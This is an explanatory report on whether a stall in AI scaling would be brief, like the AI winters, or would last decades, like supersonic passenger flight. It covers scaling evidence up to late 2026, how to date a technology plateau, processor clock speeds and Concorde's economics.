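# Would a stall in AI scaling last? Testing the AI winters against supersonic flight, nuclear power, fusion and crewed deep-space flight

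## AI winters and the question of how long a scaling stall would last

Scaling artificial intelligence (AI) means improving systems by using more computing power, data and money to train and run them. It has driven most of the field's progress since about 2012. A scaling stall would be a period in which more computing power and money stop producing clearly more capable AI, or stop being available. No general stall had occurred by December 2026. Many people expect any stall to be short, because AI research recovered from both of its earlier slumps, known as the AI winters. But other technologies, including supersonic passenger flight and nuclear power, stalled for decades. Forecasts of how long an AI stall would last depend heavily on which of these precedents the forecaster uses.

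### How scaling works

Modern AI systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A model stores what it learns in parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. Training and running a model both take computing power, or "compute". Researchers found that models improve predictably as parameters, data and compute grow, and called these patterns scaling laws. In the usual form, prediction error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is a small positive number. Each time developers want to cut the error by the same percentage, they have to multiply compute by the same factor, so steady progress requires exponentially growing compute.

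The inputs have grown exponentially, according to figures compiled by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries). The compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and its cost rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Since 2024 developers have also scaled by rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers, which teaches step-by-step reasoning, and by letting models compute for longer on each question.

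Under this definition, a stall could start in two ways. Returns might fade, so that larger models predict text better without doing more useful work, or the inputs might run short. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that training runs 10,000 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, are feasible by 2030, with electricity supply starting to limit growth at about that date. Investors could stop funding larger runs before then.

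### The evidence to December 2026

Observers had already suspected a stall in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model, yet people who rated chatbot answers side by side did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, which was probably much smaller. GPT-5 also did poorly in such ratings. But GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a competition mathematics exam, against 42% for GPT-4o. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought most users never asked questions hard enough to reveal the difference.

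Better evidence came in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal measurements of log-perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. To compute it, one takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then averages over the whole text. Lower is better. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 at the pretraining stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the measurements. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Raschka (2026) used the same data to reach the conclusion in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

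The data come from one company and one test set, taken from the company's own code. A falling score also doesn't show how much of the change came from more compute and how much from better methods. But the fall is hard to reconcile with a stall, as are the results of tests of what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its latest round of results that month. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

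Some experts doubt that scaling can go much further. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI convenes an expert panel every five years, and its 2026 panel concluded that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that compute for leading models costs too much. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), a news article on the findings, reports that the panel expects the next phase to rest on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, though more reasoning time also uses more compute. The cost problem is more serious than the data shortage, because the panel also found that AI "is not yet paying its way", and a stall can start with investors withdrawing money as easily as with technical limits.

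### Why the duration matters

Many researchers think the gravest dangers from AI would come from systems more capable than today's. If only further scaling can produce such systems, a stall postpones those dangers for as long as it lasts. A five-year stall beginning in January 2027 would end in 2032, with mostly the same companies, chip factories and laws in place. People preparing for more powerful systems would gain some time and should carry on much as before. A forty-year stall would end in 2067, when someone starting a doctorate today would be near retirement. Training researchers and building lasting institutions would then make more sense than rushing out safeguards designed for current models, and some of the money for this work would do more good if spent on other risks.

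Overestimating the length of a stall can also do more harm than underestimating it. A government that expects a stall to last forty years may disband its expert teams, only to need them shortly afterwards if the stall ends after five. If it instead underestimates the stall, it will mostly have spent too much, even if the stall lasts forty years rather than the five it planned for.

All this assumes that the danger depends on scaling. Harm from existing models would continue through a stall. Algorithms also improve. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, after five years (seven and a half halvings), a training run of unchanged size would do the work of one about 180 times larger. So if only the growth of compute stopped, AI progress might slow down without stopping.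 Analysts disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving at that pace, because some of the most important recent ideas help large models a great deal but small models only a little.

### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research. The first followed very confident predictions. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. Machine translation and other prominent projects fell far short of expectations. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for Britain's science funding council, and Britain then ended support for AI at most of its universities. The US military's research agency, DARPA,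 cut back its open-ended AI grants around the same time. The usual dates for this winter are 1974 to 1980.

Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Companies bought them to configure computers and diagnose faults, and Japan's government began a national programme to build machines for this kind of reasoning. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed on cases their writers had not foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed, and DARPA again cut its AI spending. Some accounts end this second winter in 1993 and others in 2000. The later date makes sense if judged by the field's reputation, since many researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence" through the 1990s. But the field was still producing results in those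 years, such as the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion by IBM's Deep Blue.

The first AI winter lasted six years and the second lasted six or thirteen, depending on the dates used. Both were short compared with the decades that other technologies spent stalled, but if the second lasted thirteen years, AI was in a slump for 19 of the 26 years from 1974 to 2000.

The winters are also difficult to treat as precedents because they were periods of low funding and interest, and the funding came back for a different method from the one that had disappointed. Neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, drew extravagant press coverage in 1958, lost favour around 1970 and revived in the mid-1980s. They did not dominate the field until after 2012, when developers had enough data and compute to scale them. AI as a field recovered from its first winter in six years, but neural networks took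 about four decades. The second figure could be a reasonable guide to how long *scaling* would take to resume after a stall.

### Reference classes and the four comparison technologies

Forecasters who lack a reliable theory of a case often look at how similar cases turned out. The set of similar cases is a reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred within it. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but seven of ten neighbours who had their kitchens replaced waited more than ten weeks. The ten kitchens are the reference class, and the base rate of waiting more than ten weeks is 70%, which is a better starting point than the builder's promise. The base rate depends on which cases are in the class. If three of the neighbours also had a wall knocked down and all three waited more than ten weeks, a homeowner who wants a wall knocked down should probably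 put the chance of waiting that long above 70%.

For AI, the most obvious reference class is AI's own past, and there the base rate is perfect: two slumps, two recoveries, both within thirteen years. But two cases from one field are very few. Four other technologies make the opposite outcome look plausible:

- Supersonic passenger flight reached regular service with Concorde in 1976, and no airline has offered it since Concorde retired in 2003.
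- Nuclear fission power expanded quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, and its share of the world's electricity then peaked in the mid-1990s and declined.
- Fusion energy, the attempt to generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, made rapid experimental progress up to the 1990s but has yet to supply a power grid.
- Crewed deep-space flight took astronauts to the Moon between 1968 and 1972, and for more than fifty years afterwards nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit.

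Supersonic flight, nuclear power, fusion and crewed deep-space flight were chosen because they stalled, so their decades-long stalls are weak evidence of how often stalls last that long. Some critics go further and doubt that any reference class fits AI. The four cases do show that a technology can stop advancing for a generation despite working machines, government money and public enthusiasm.

### The OECD scenarios

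Official forecasters have also made comparisons outside AI. Hobbs and colleagues described four ways AI could develop by 2030, based on evidence up to October 2025, and gave each a historical analogue. They declined to assign probabilities. Most of the experts they consulted expected progress to slow or to continue at its recent pace, but some found a stall plausible.

| Scenario | Historical analogue | Assumption about the length of tasks AI can do | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
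|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Speed of passenger aircraft | Levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Antibiotic discovery | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Moore's law | Doubles every seven months, as before | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than 1 month |

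Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, but their speed then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Speed is only one measure of progress in aircraft, though. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the drugs that were easy to find with existing methods. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, a trend known as Moore's law.

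AI winters appear in the paper only in passing, as a precedent for a period without new algorithms. The aircraft comparison suggests a far longer halt than the winters do, since airliners today fly no faster than in the 1960s. But the scenarios stop at 2030, so a stall that ended in 2031 would look the same in them as one that ended in 2070. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on this OECD research and also stops at 2030. Its summary treats a slowdown or plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible by then.

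The task lengths in the table come from a method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes in 2025. Hobbs and colleagues doubled this for their stall scenario and reported the result as four hours, though it is a little over four and a half.

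Models passed that level almost at once. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the longest horizon when she made her January forecasts was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The next version, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. METR had few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower bound is above the stall scenario's level for 2030. By November 2026, after METR had added longer tasks, the best models could finish work that takes a person about a week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

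If a week means forty hours, that is about ten times the stall scenario's figure. It is also close to the slowed-progress scenario's "2 days", which means 48 hours of work because the OECD paper counts a day as 24 hours. A stall that began in December 2026 would leave AI at roughly the level projected for 2030 in the slowed-progress scenario.

These horizons overstate what models can do in an ordinary job, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the models' designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success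 rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. OpenAI's internal figure still grew between June and October 2026, though much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. An early stall would therefore leave models that can do a week of well-specified programming but still need people to choose the work and judge the result.

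## Deciding what counts as a plateau

Whether a technology has stalled depends on the measure. Airliners stopped getting faster decades ago, for example, but have steadily improved and now burn much less fuel. A plateau is a period of at least five years in which a chosen measure does not improve after sustained growth. It is lasting if it continues for 25 years or more and temporary if it ends sooner. In a capability plateau the measure is the best performance anyone achieves, and in a deployment plateau it is how much people use a technology that already works. One kind can occur without the other. Supersonic passenger service ended when Concorde retired in 2003, but air forces kept flying supersonic jets.

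### Aircraft

The Geography of Transport Systems, an online textbook, lists airliner speeds by year of first service. The Douglas DC-3 flew at 346 km/h in 1935 and the Boeing 707 at 897 km/h in 1958, a rise of about 4% a year. The Boeing 787, which the table dates to 2012, flies at 902 km/h, a gain of less than 1% over the 707 in 54 years.

Other sources give different speeds, but they also show cruising speed flattening around 1960. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, an explainer from 2009, puts the 707 at 525 knots (972 km/h) and later airliners at 480 to 510 knots, which would mean that airliners have slowed down. The textbook also lists the Airbus A380 at 1,050 km/h, which is probably its maximum speed. Even if it were a cruising speed, growth after 1958 would have been only about 0.3% a year.

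The speed record for crewed jets rose for longer before it flattened, but it has now stood for fifty years, which makes it a lasting capability plateau. On 28 July 1976 two US Air Force officers flew an SR-71 Blackbird, a reconnaissance aircraft, at 3,529.56 km/h, averaged over two runs along a 25 km course. *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), from the FAI, the world governing body for aviation records, confirmed that the record still stood, and 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that no crewed air-breathing aircraft had matched it as of 2026.

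Its starting date is debatable. The previous record, which a close relative of the SR-71 set in 1965, was only about 6% lower, so most of the growth was over by then. According to Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds*, several pilots flew the SR-71 faster than the official record on flights that were not sanctioned record attempts. The X-15 rocket planes flew even faster but did not qualify because they were launched in mid-air from another aircraft, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a manned aircraft*.

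Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, modelled the fuel that new jets need to carry a tonne one kilometre and found that, by contrast, it fell by 43% between 1970 and 2024, or about 1% a year. *Overturning conventional wisdom on aircraft efficiency trends*, an earlier study by their employer, the clean-transport research group ICCT, estimated that new aircraft in 2010 could carry each seat roughly twice as far on the same fuel as those in 1960. But fuel burn per tonne-kilometre hardly changed from 1995 to 2004, while manufacturers went on building older designs. It fell by 3.5% a year from 2015 to 2019, then rose slightly from 2020 to 2024, when only four new types entered service. By the five-year rule, 1995 to 2004 was a temporary plateau, and 2020 to 2024 may be the start of another.

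Airliner speeds stopped rising and fuel use fell for the same reason. Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor whom MIT School of Engineering consulted, explained that flying faster burns more fuel per passenger-mile. Modern engines have large front fans that push most of the air around the core, and they work best at lower speeds. A slower aircraft can also have wings with less sweep, which makes it lighter and cheaper. Boeing designed a faster airliner, the Sonic Cruiser, to fly at Mach 0.98, just under the speed of sound. The New England Skeptical Society (2017) recounts that Boeing dropped it in 2002 and turned to the 787 Dreamliner, which cruises at Mach 0.85.

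Even the SR-71's speed record may still stand as much because of lack of demand as because of engineering limits. *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026) relays reports that NASA had taken an SR-71 off display and was exploring whether it could fly again. *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) says the airframe can exceed its known top speed and discusses fitting it with new engines.

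### Processors

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second. In 2002 Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz (GHz), or ten billion cycles a second, and demonstrated a chip running at 4.7 GHz. By early 2004, AnandTech reported, Intel was instead promising in its presentations chips with several processing units, or cores, working side by side.

Clock speed then stopped rising, but computers kept getting faster. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) compares test results for programs that run on one core. Their speed rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 52% a year. A Pentium 4 from February 2004 ran at 3.2 GHz and scored 8.1, while a Pentium G850 from June 2011 scored 31.7 at only 2.9 GHz. That is growth of about 20% a year, so progress slowed sharply but did not plateau.

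Total computing power grew much faster because engineers added cores. China's LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026), performs about 2.2 billion billion calculations a second using 13.8 million cores. Each core runs at 1.55 GHz, less than half the Pentium 4's clock speed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

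Heat caused the switch. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is its voltage and f its clock speed. Higher clock speeds usually need higher voltages, so in practice power rises roughly with f³. A core slowed to 80% of its original speed needs about half the power (0.8³ = 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as the original and do up to 1.6 times the work, provided the program can be split between them. Faster clocks were therefore "not worth the cost" (Ross 2008, *Why CPU Frequency Stalled*).

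One measure can level off while a technology keeps improving, as clock speed did in computing in about 2005. The same could happen with model size in AI. Developers might stop enlarging their models and spend the money on longer reasoning instead. If the models became more useful as a result, model size would have reached a plateau without a scaling stall.

### Rules for dating a plateau

These cases suggest four rules:

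1. Name the measure first, and prefer one that users care about over one that engineers happened to use to get there.
2. Date the start from the last clear improvement and the end from the moment the measure passes its old best. Where the start is arguable, as with the 1965 and 1976 speed records, give both dates. Don't count a slowdown as a plateau.
3. Record capability and deployment separately.
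4. Ask whether people could not go further or did not think it worth the cost.

The last rule is the hardest to apply, because physics often determines the cost and buyers then decide whether to pay it. But the distinction affects how long a plateau is likely to last. Progress has to wait for a discovery if nobody knows how to go further. When the obstacle is cost, a change in prices or demand could restart progress without new science. It may never restart, though, if a substitute meets the need well enough, as extra cores did for processors.

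### Whether a trend line gives warning

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, used clock speed and aircraft speed to question AI forecasts in a 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that every exponential trend ends eventually, but that the trend line doesn't show when the end is near. Chipmakers stopped competing on clock speed, and the pressure to raise it disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the end of AI scaling to be a business decision too, which would make it hard to predict.

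The early part of a trend line cannot show where growth will level off. Growth that levels off often follows an S-curve, y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t−m))), where L is the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the growth rate. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly the exponential L·e^(−km)·e^(kt). The ceiling and the midpoint affect the early data only through the single number L·e^(−km), so the data cannot determine either one separately. If a quantity doubles every year, for example, a ceiling about a thousand times higher with a midpoint ten years later fits the early points equally well.

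Other measures can give warning of a plateau, though. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows that chips' power consumption also rose exponentially before levelling off, and attributes the end of the rise in clock speed to power. Anyone tracking electricity use and cooling could have foreseen the problem. For AI, the comparable measures are the cost of training and whether revenue keeps up with it. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But 2023 was an exceptional year, and the current growth is still far from a plateau.

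Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor expected in 2024 is now out of date. They thought scaling might have "a couple of orders of magnitude" left, a factor of about 100, or might already be over. Scaling continued, with OpenAI's computing power growing about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's own measurements also show its models' text prediction improving faster in 2026 than before. The factor of 100 remains untested, since training runs that grow fourfold a year would take a little over three years to reach it. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that building bigger models made little business sense. OpenAI did build one, GPT-4.5, and its lukewarm reception partly supported their view.

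By late 2024, news reports said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all struggling with their next models, and many in the industry said scaling was over. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor rightly called that premature. They also observed that models trained to reason step by step did poorly as agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research from its code, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 24%, while the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 38%. They thought the causes looked fairly easy to fix, and they were right. Kapoor declared CORE-Bench solved in December 2025. They also expected extra reasoning time to help most where answers can be checked, and METR's 2026 trials of tasks that call for judgment suggest that this has held up better than the observation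 about agents.

### AI performance during the winters

By these rules, the AI winters were falls in funding and reputation. Whether performance also stopped improving is a separate question. Chess has the best long record, because programs played in human tournaments and earned ratings on the same scale as people. MIT's Mac Hack VI reached roughly 1,500 in the late 1960s. In 1978, in the middle of the first winter, Northwestern University's Chess 4.7 played at a little over 2,000 and won a game against the international master David Levy. Belle, from Bell Labs, reached 2,250 in 1983, and Deep Thought reached about 2,550 in 1989, two years into the second winter. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then rated about 2,800.

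That is around 50 points a year from the late 1960s to 1989, with no flat stretch of five years in either winter. The ratings are based on few games, and the American and international scales differ somewhat, but the resulting errors could not hide a plateau of six or thirteen years.

Speech recognition is a less clear case. In 1976, the year DARPA ended its main speech programme, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system could recognise continuous speech from a handful of speakers, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Twelve years later, the same university's Sphinx had a vocabulary of about the same size but could also recognise speech from new speakers. Vocabulary size alone therefore suggests a plateau, even though handling new speakers was a large advance. For much of the rest of AI, nobody can plot progress at all. Machine translation, for example, had no widely used automatic score until 2002.

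Chess programs improved largely because faster computers let them look further ahead, and the computer industry kept making faster machines even when AI funding fell. A scaling stall might be different, because AI companies now buy much of the world's most advanced computing hardware. If their investors withdrew, computing power could grow more slowly too. The winters show how quickly AI funding can recover, but not how quickly AI recovers from a capability plateau, because chess programs, which have the clearest record, did not plateau.

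### Sorting the four technologies

In *Invention and Innovation* (2023), the energy scholar Vaclav Smil puts nuclear fission and supersonic flight in one group of disappointing technologies, those that were expected to dominate their fields and did not. He puts controlled fusion in another, inventions that people are still waiting for. The book has no chapter on crewed spaceflight, which is closer to fission than to fusion because the Apollo spacecraft worked and the United States stopped paying for them. However, no one had expected trips to the Moon to dominate a market.

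| Technology | Smil's group | Main measure | Type of plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic passenger flight | Failed to dominate | Passengers carried | Deployment |
| Nuclear fission power | Failed to dominate | Share of the world's electricity | Deployment |
| Fusion energy | Still awaited | Energy produced relative to energy put in | Capability |
| Crewed deep-space flight | Not in the book | People sent beyond low Earth orbit | Deployment |

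Fusion cannot have had a deployment plateau, because nobody has deployed it yet. The other three technologies worked, and Smil's grouping doesn't explain why people stopped using or expanding them. *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of his book in American Affairs, contrasts his emphasis on physical trade-offs, such as drag at high speed, with the investor Peter Thiel's view that regulation and bureaucracy hold technology back. The reviewer largely sides with Thiel, arguing that fission and supersonic flight faced alarmist politics as well as poor economics. If so, a change of policy could end their plateaus sooner than one would expect from the engineering alone.

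AI could end up in either of Smil's groups. More than a billion people already use it, so if deployment stalled, AI would resemble fission, a working technology that spread less far than its backers expected. Systems able to do nearly all human work do not yet exist. If scaling stopped short of them, they would join fusion among the inventions still awaited, even while today's models remained in everyday use.

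## Supersonic passenger flight

In the 1960s governments and airlines expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast a market for 500 of them by 1990. Boeing designed the 747 so that it could carry freight once faster jets had taken its passengers. Only 14 Concordes and a few Soviet Tu-144s ever carried paying passengers.

### From the first forecasts to 2003

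In November 1962, Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. Pan Am, then the leading US international airline, took options on six in June 1963, and the next day President Kennedy announced an American competitor. Boeing won the contract with the 2707, which was meant to carry about 250 people at Mach 2.7, compared with 100 at Mach 2 for Concorde. By the end of the decade, 26 airlines had reserved 122 of the Boeings, and 16 had taken options on 74 Concordes. But the American programme depended on public money, its costs kept rising, and opponents warned of sonic booms and damage to the atmosphere. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding it, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

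The Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing its six crew and eight people on the ground. Aeroflot began passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan in November 1977 and stopped after seven months and 55 flights. The service was so brief that people often forget it. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026), for example, calls Concorde the only passenger jet to have flown faster than sound.

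Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options on 31 January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed. Only the state-owned carriers, British Airways and Air France, bought the aircraft, taking seven each and paying a nominal price for the last few. Both began service on 21 January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, but demand had fallen after the September 11 attacks, and Airbus no longer wanted to support such a small fleet. Air France ended its service in May 2003 and British Airways in October.

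The last new Concorde reached its airline in 1980, so the fleet stopped growing 46 years ago. Concorde service ended 23 years ago. Boom Supersonic, the Denver company furthest along with a successor, plans its first deliveries for 2029. Even if Boom meets that date, the plateau will have passed 25 years by either count, so it counts as lasting.

### Wave drag and the sonic boom

An aircraft in steady flight needs lift equal to its weight and thrust equal to its drag. The ratio of lift to drag, L/D, therefore determines how much thrust the engines must produce for a given weight. With an L/D of 17, each tonne of thrust holds up 17 tonnes of aircraft.

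Below the speed of sound, pressure disturbances travel ahead of an aircraft, so the air starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. A supersonic aircraft outruns these disturbances, and they pile up into shock waves, thin layers in which the air's pressure and temperature jump. The engines have to supply the energy that goes into the shock waves, and this extra resistance is called wave drag. For an ideally streamlined body, wave drag is proportional to volume²/length⁴, so making the body 10% longer without adding volume cuts the drag by about a third. This is why Concorde was almost as long as a 747, with a cabin less than half as wide.

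Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 2 was only about 7, compared with roughly 17 for a 747 at Mach 0.85. Better design could have closed only part of the gap. Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist whose research led to Concorde's wing, proposed a rule of thumb for the best achievable ratio, 4(M + 3)/M, where M is the Mach number. This formula gives 10 at Mach 2 and 18 at Mach 0.85.

The shock waves also spread down to the ground, where people hear them as a double bang. This sonic boom follows the aircraft along the whole supersonic part of the route, not just where it passes Mach 1, and Concorde's covered a strip about 80 km wide. In 1964 the FAA had military jets produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see whether people would get used to them. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not.

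### Concorde's fuel per seat

The Breguet range equation shows how much fuel an aircraft needs for a given distance. An aircraft of weight W needs thrust of W/(L/D). If its engines burn c kilograms of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust and it flies at speed V, then over each kilometre it burns a fraction c/(V × L/D) of its current weight. Adding this up over a distance R, as the aircraft gets lighter, gives:

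fuel burned = W₁ × (e^(Rc/(V × L/D)) − 1)

Here W₁ is the weight on arrival. The table applies the equation to a flight of 5,550 km, about the distance from London to New York, using round figures for Concorde and the first version of the 747. Both aircraft are full, each passenger weighs 100 kg with luggage, and each aircraft lands with 15 tonnes of fuel in reserve.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 |
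|---|---|---|
| Speed, V | 2,130 km/h | 905 km/h |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7.1 | 17 |
| Fuel per hour per kg of thrust, c | 1.20 kg | 0.63 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 366 |
| Empty weight | 79 t | 162 t |
| Weight on arrival, W₁ | 104 t | 214 t |
| Fuel burned | 57.5 t | 54.6 t |
| Fuel per seat | 575 kg | 149 kg |

Concorde and the 747 burned nearly the same amount of fuel, but the 747 carried 3.7 times as many people. Concorde used more fuel per seat because of its drag and weight. Drag roughly doubled the fuel needed per tonne of aircraft, and Concorde had 1.04 tonnes of aircraft, passenger and reserve fuel to carry for each seat, against 0.58 for the 747. Its engines slightly offset this. They burned about twice as much fuel an hour for the same thrust, but the aircraft covered 2.4 times the distance in that hour. Together, these factors put Concorde's fuel use per seat at about 3.9 times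 the 747's.

The equation assumes that the aircraft cruise for the whole flight. Both burned more than that, especially Concorde, which used afterburners (devices that inject extra fuel into the exhaust) to take off and to accelerate past Mach 1. Dividing by 366 seats also averages fuel use over three classes. A first-class seat takes up several times as much floor space as an economy seat, so Concorde's disadvantage was much smaller relative to first class.

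### Why airlines did not buy it

Pan Am and TWA withdrew from Concorde nine months before the oil embargo of October 1973, so the oil crisis can't explain their cancellations, though many people blame it. US airlines were paying about 12 cents a gallon for jet fuel in 1972, so Concorde's extra fuel would have cost around $17 a seat across the Atlantic. By 1980 the price was nearly 90 cents and the extra cost above $120, which helps explain why nobody ordered a Concorde later.

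Pan Am's stated reasons at the time were that Concorde had less range, carried a smaller load and cost more to run than the new wide-bodied jets, so it would need much higher fares. It also cost more to buy than a 747. Even if it made twice as many crossings a day, it would offer little more than half as many seats.

Most passengers preferred cheaper seats on slower flights. In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London on Concorde cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. Concorde saved about seven hours over the two flights, so passengers who chose it over the cheapest ticket paid over $1,000 for each hour saved. Those who chose it over first class paid far less per hour, and there were enough of them for British Airways to cover Concorde's running costs from the early 1980s. But the airline never had to recover the cost of developing the aircraft.

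That cost had grown from an estimate of at most £170 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion by 1973, partly through inflation. Spread over 14 aircraft, £1 billion is about £71 million each, three times what Concorde sold for. Over the 500 in the FAA's forecast, it would have been £2 million each. High costs were partly why so few were built, but the small production run then kept costs high. It also stopped Concorde from improving. The manufacturers had designed a version with better wings and quieter engines that needed no afterburners, but dropped it because they had no buyers.

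Concorde's noise did more to delay its service to New York than to limit its sales. James Lighthill, whose 1973 report contributed to the first AI winter, showed in 1952 that a jet's noise power rises with roughly the eighth power of its exhaust speed. Concorde's narrow engines were loud because they pushed out a small amount of air very fast, and New York's airport authority kept the aircraft out until a court overruled it in October 1977. Pan Am had given up its options to buy Concorde more than four years earlier. Noise would have mattered more if airlines had needed airports to accept hundreds of Concordes.

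### Testing the effect of the overland ban

The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over US land took effect in April 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) says the agency acted on surveys showing public concern about noise. Like the oil crisis, the ban came after the American cancellations, but the FAA had proposed it in 1970, so the airlines knew to expect it.

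Routes where no ban applied are a better test. Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, which had large cities near both coasts and the world's richest long-distance market. British Airways and Air France tried routes to Rio de Janeiro, Caracas, Washington and Miami, but dropped them all. From the mid-1990s, New York was the only destination either airline served supersonically all year round. Higher speed would have saved the most time across the Pacific, but Tokyo is about 8,800 km from Los Angeles and Concorde could fly about 7,000 km at most.

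The Soviet government let the Tu-144 fly supersonically over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, yet it averaged only 58 passengers a flight. This is weak evidence about demand, because the aircraft was unreliable and Aeroflot did not set fares or schedules to make a profit.

Defenders of the regulatory explanation reply that the Atlantic test is unfair because the ban had already hurt Concorde's commercial prospects before it entered service. If routes across the United States had been open, airlines might have ordered enough aircraft to pay for development and for a better second version, which could have made the ocean routes profitable too. Several European countries also banned supersonic flight, which shrank the market further.

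Nobody can rule out that the ban caused the plateau, and the development cost per aircraft shows how much a larger market would have helped. But spreading the £1 billion development cost over more aircraft would not have changed the drag or the number of seats, and Pan Am's complaints were about range, load and running costs. The ban probably made an already small market tiny. It could account for the whole plateau only if it prevented technical improvements large enough to offset a fuel burn per seat nearly four times as high.

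### The attempt to restart

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the overland ban. On 30 June 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would limit noise instead of speed. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) describes the proposed standards as interim, with final noise standards due by mid-2027. By June 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to allow overland supersonic flights that produce no boom on the ground, but the Senate had yet to vote on it, according to Aerospace America.

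A noise limit would open land routes to aircraft quiet enough to meet it. It wouldn't reduce fuel use or development costs, and it wouldn't have allowed Concorde to fly overland at Mach 2.

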